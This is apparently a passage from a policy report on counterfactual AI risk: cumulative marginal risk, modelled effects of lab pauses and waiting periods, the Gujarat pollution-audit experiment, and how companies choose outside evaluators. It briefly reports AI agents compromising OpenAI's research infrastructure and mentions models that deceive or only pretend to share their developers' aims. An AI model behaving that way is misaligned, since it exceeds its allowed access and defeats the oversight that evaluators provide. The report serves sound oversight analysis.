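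A different problem arises when each developer adds a little risk and the next one treats the new level as normal. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe starts at 10%, and every developer considers it acceptable to raise the existing risk by 3%. The first raises it to 10.3%. If ten developers do this in turn, the risk is multiplied by 1.03 ten times:

10% × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 13.4%

Total risk has risen by 34%, although no developer added more than 3%. If each of them does the same with three generations of models, the risk reaches about 24%. A limit measured from the original level would prevent this. If developers could raise the risk by no more than 10% in total, only the first three could go ahead. Somebody would have to track the total, though, and decide who can use the allowance.

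### What happened when laboratories held back

If laboratories are right that one developer's restraint changes little, recent attempts at restraint should show it. OpenAI's restriction on its Astra model in August 2026 was a small test. Other training work took up about 85% of the computing power it freed. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all computing power in use, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

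The restriction may have reduced risk by more than that. OpenAI imposed it because Astra might have been capable of very serious cyberattacks, and the models that replaced Astra may not have been. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The substitution took place within one company, so it is only indirect evidence of how rivals would respond.

A broader restriction a few weeks earlier had a larger effect on computing. After discovering on 20 July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that this training relied on. Computing power for the training fell sharply while teams adapted. Researchers can easily switch to another model unless a restriction covers all of them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement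 learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his view that the delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

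The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

It also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

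| Restraint | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and delays each one's help in building the next. But the effect is still much smaller than Amodei hopes for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

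In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They based their estimates on the AI Futures Project's model, so their work doesn't test that model's assumptions. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, and low estimates for milder measures support its case.

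All these estimates concern speed. Anthropic delayed its training mainly to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, and those benefits could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

The estimate of two to three days also weakens the case against a company pausing alone. If a six-week delay hardly slows progress towards powerful AI, the company may not fall far behind the frontier, and so could be careful more often. It might still lose customers if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

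### Reporting both kinds of risk

According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers judge their security measures relative to open models, which anyone can download. The Code, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is less clear about whether they may do the same for safety measures, which limit what a model will do.

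The exception for open models is easier to defend than a general one. Anyone can test an open model's capabilities, users can often remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it. Restricting a model that is no more capable than an open one would therefore achieve little. Outsiders know less about a rival's closed model, and the rival could strengthen its protections at any time.

For other cases, developers can partly address the problem by publishing absolute and marginal risk together. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models, even if their marginal contribution is limited, and to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with rivals'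 and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small share is a major reason for the decision, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company.

In the example with two developers, each would then report a marginal risk of zero and an absolute risk of 5%, so readers could see that the zeros did not mean the models were safe. In the example with ten, the last developer would have to disclose both its own 3% increase and that total risk had reached 13.4%.

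Publishing estimates of both absolute and marginal risk would not make any developer stop. Williams and Freund expect that a pause would attract more attention than a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. Absolute risk is also harder to estimate than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. This is one reason companies turned to marginal risk.

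Someone would also have to combine the companies' figures, and simple addition would not work. Adding the two developers' absolute risks gives 10%, twice the true figure, while adding their marginal risks gives zero. To calculate the total risk, a regulator would need to know how much the dangers from different models overlap, which would require information from all the companies.

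## Who appoints and pays the checker

AI companies already show outside evaluators some of the information behind their risk estimates, but the companies choose the evaluators. Carbon developers also chose their own auditors, while California's energy regulator hired the people who checked the utilities' savings. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, tested how much these arrangements matter.

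### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

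*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and ran it for two years.

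| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers used these results to score each auditor:

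error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

An auditor who reported 140 units of a pollutant when the college found 200 had an error of −0.5 if the standard deviation was 120. The researchers averaged the errors across pollutants and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that complied with the law without looking suspiciously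 good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not only due to honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants and had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the study, so an accurate report could be expensive for a plant.

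The experiment tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the fund had only paid auditors more, they could have kept the extra money and continued to make up readings. If the colleges had only repeated the measurements, auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. The researchers found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

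### Nobody can measure a counterfactual twice

A second inspector can check the auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure how much the factory would have polluted without its filter. Someone who checks a counterfactual claim can only make another estimate, and two honest estimates can be far apart, as Kwa's and Greenblatt's were for the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

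Paying for accuracy would be harder still. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed with a second evaluator, the evaluators would earn the most by making conventional assumptions. Before METR's 2025 trial, almost everyone expected AI to speed up experienced programmers. An evaluator who had correctly predicted a slowdown would have earned less for disagreeing with the second evaluator.

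Repeat checks can still catch errors in the facts behind an estimate. A second surveyor can visit the same households to see whether they use their new cookstoves, and a second evaluator can recount the answers to a staff survey. Repeat visits might have exposed the false survey forms alleged in the C-Quest case, but not the larger overestimates that came from assumptions the rules allowed.

The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence about misreporting but much weaker evidence about honest misjudgement. An auditor who doesn't depend on the developer for work would probably also be more willing to reject a convenient baseline, but the experiment didn't test this.

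### The terms that AI companies offer

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under a nondisclosure agreement. It saw Anthropic's internal review of the report, the staff survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and said it wanted companies to have only the right to redact in future.

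METR showed Anthropic its criticisms before publication, including that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published two reviews, one of the report it had received and one that assumed the corrections. It recommended that readers use the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's mistake would have been much less visible.

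Companies have had similar control over other reviews. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions.

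OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.

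| | METR's review of the February report | METR's staff at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Payment from the company | METR's description of the process mentions none | None for the assessment METR published in November | None |
| What the evaluator sees | Selected unpublished documents and answers to questions | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected models, tests and records |
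| Who controls publication | Anthropic had a veto | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

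METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He welcomes all four agreements but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

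Neither METR's November assessment nor Transluce's pilot involves a fee from the company, which avoids one of the problems in Gujarat. But both evaluators still depend on companies for access to the most advanced models, which they need to do their work, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite them back. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them.

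None of the arrangements includes anything like the unannounced repeat measurements. In principle, a company could give two evaluators the same data and ask them to work separately. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

The work of OpenAI's four assessors also has little to do with counterfactual impact. They will study whether its models behave badly and whether its monitoring would detect this. Their findings won't establish how much the models speed up OpenAI's research or how much danger they add to that already posed by rivals' models.

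### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a counterfactual claim, estimating how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

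METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the factor was 1.4.

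METR then had to judge how fast the models would have improved without AI. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was very uncertain. Suppose progress has risen from 1 unit a year to 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without it would be 1.2 units a year, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI caused 60%, progress without it would be 1.4 units, so AI has made progress about 1.4 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4).

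Even with deep access, METR had to guess the part of the estimate that nobody can observe.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

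The access was still valuable. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

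METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to use any. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest but mistaken baseline could easily fall within that exception.

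SB 53 sets its own baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. But the law doesn't require an outsider to check the comparison with public sources.

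New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty involves an outside check of a baseline.

Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help with counterfactual claims will depend on what the auditors examine. Suppose a company's framework requires a trial with a control group before each release, and the control group in one trial can use AI through a search engine. An auditor who examined the baseline would object, but one who checked only whether the company followed its framework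 would approve the trial.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Testing a model is more demanding than checking paperwork, but it only measures what the model can do. Someone still has to estimate what people could do without it.

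### Whether companies should choose their evaluators

Few organisations know how to test the most advanced models. Anthropic notes that evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do much the same job, so the researchers lost little by assigning them at random. Assigning AI evaluators at random might give a difficult assessment to a team that couldn't do it.

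Companies can also act faster than legislators and offer access that no law yet requires. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, since some of the worst risks arise while the company is still developing the model or using it internally. An evaluator inside the company can look for these risks earlier.

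Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

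METR's published work is some evidence against this. METR criticised Anthropic's survey, disclosed the redactions and published a less reassuring account of the company's acceleration than Anthropic had. But the public sees only the evaluators that companies invited. If a company avoided the evaluators most likely to embarrass it, the public couldn't tell from the good work of those it did invite.

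The need for expertise is a reason to keep the pool of evaluators small, but the company doesn't have to choose from it. A regulator could approve several organisations and assign one to each company, paying them from a fund to which all the companies contribute. Confidentiality agreements could protect secrets as they do now. California's utilities disputed the results of a similar arrangement, but they could not replace the evaluators.

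Appointing evaluators independently would not help much if they had nothing definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims. To make a claim about counterfactual impact checkable, a developer would have to state what it is comparing its model with, how it estimated that baseline and which data it used. Because carbon project developers had written down their baselines, outsiders could show how often those baselines were wrong.
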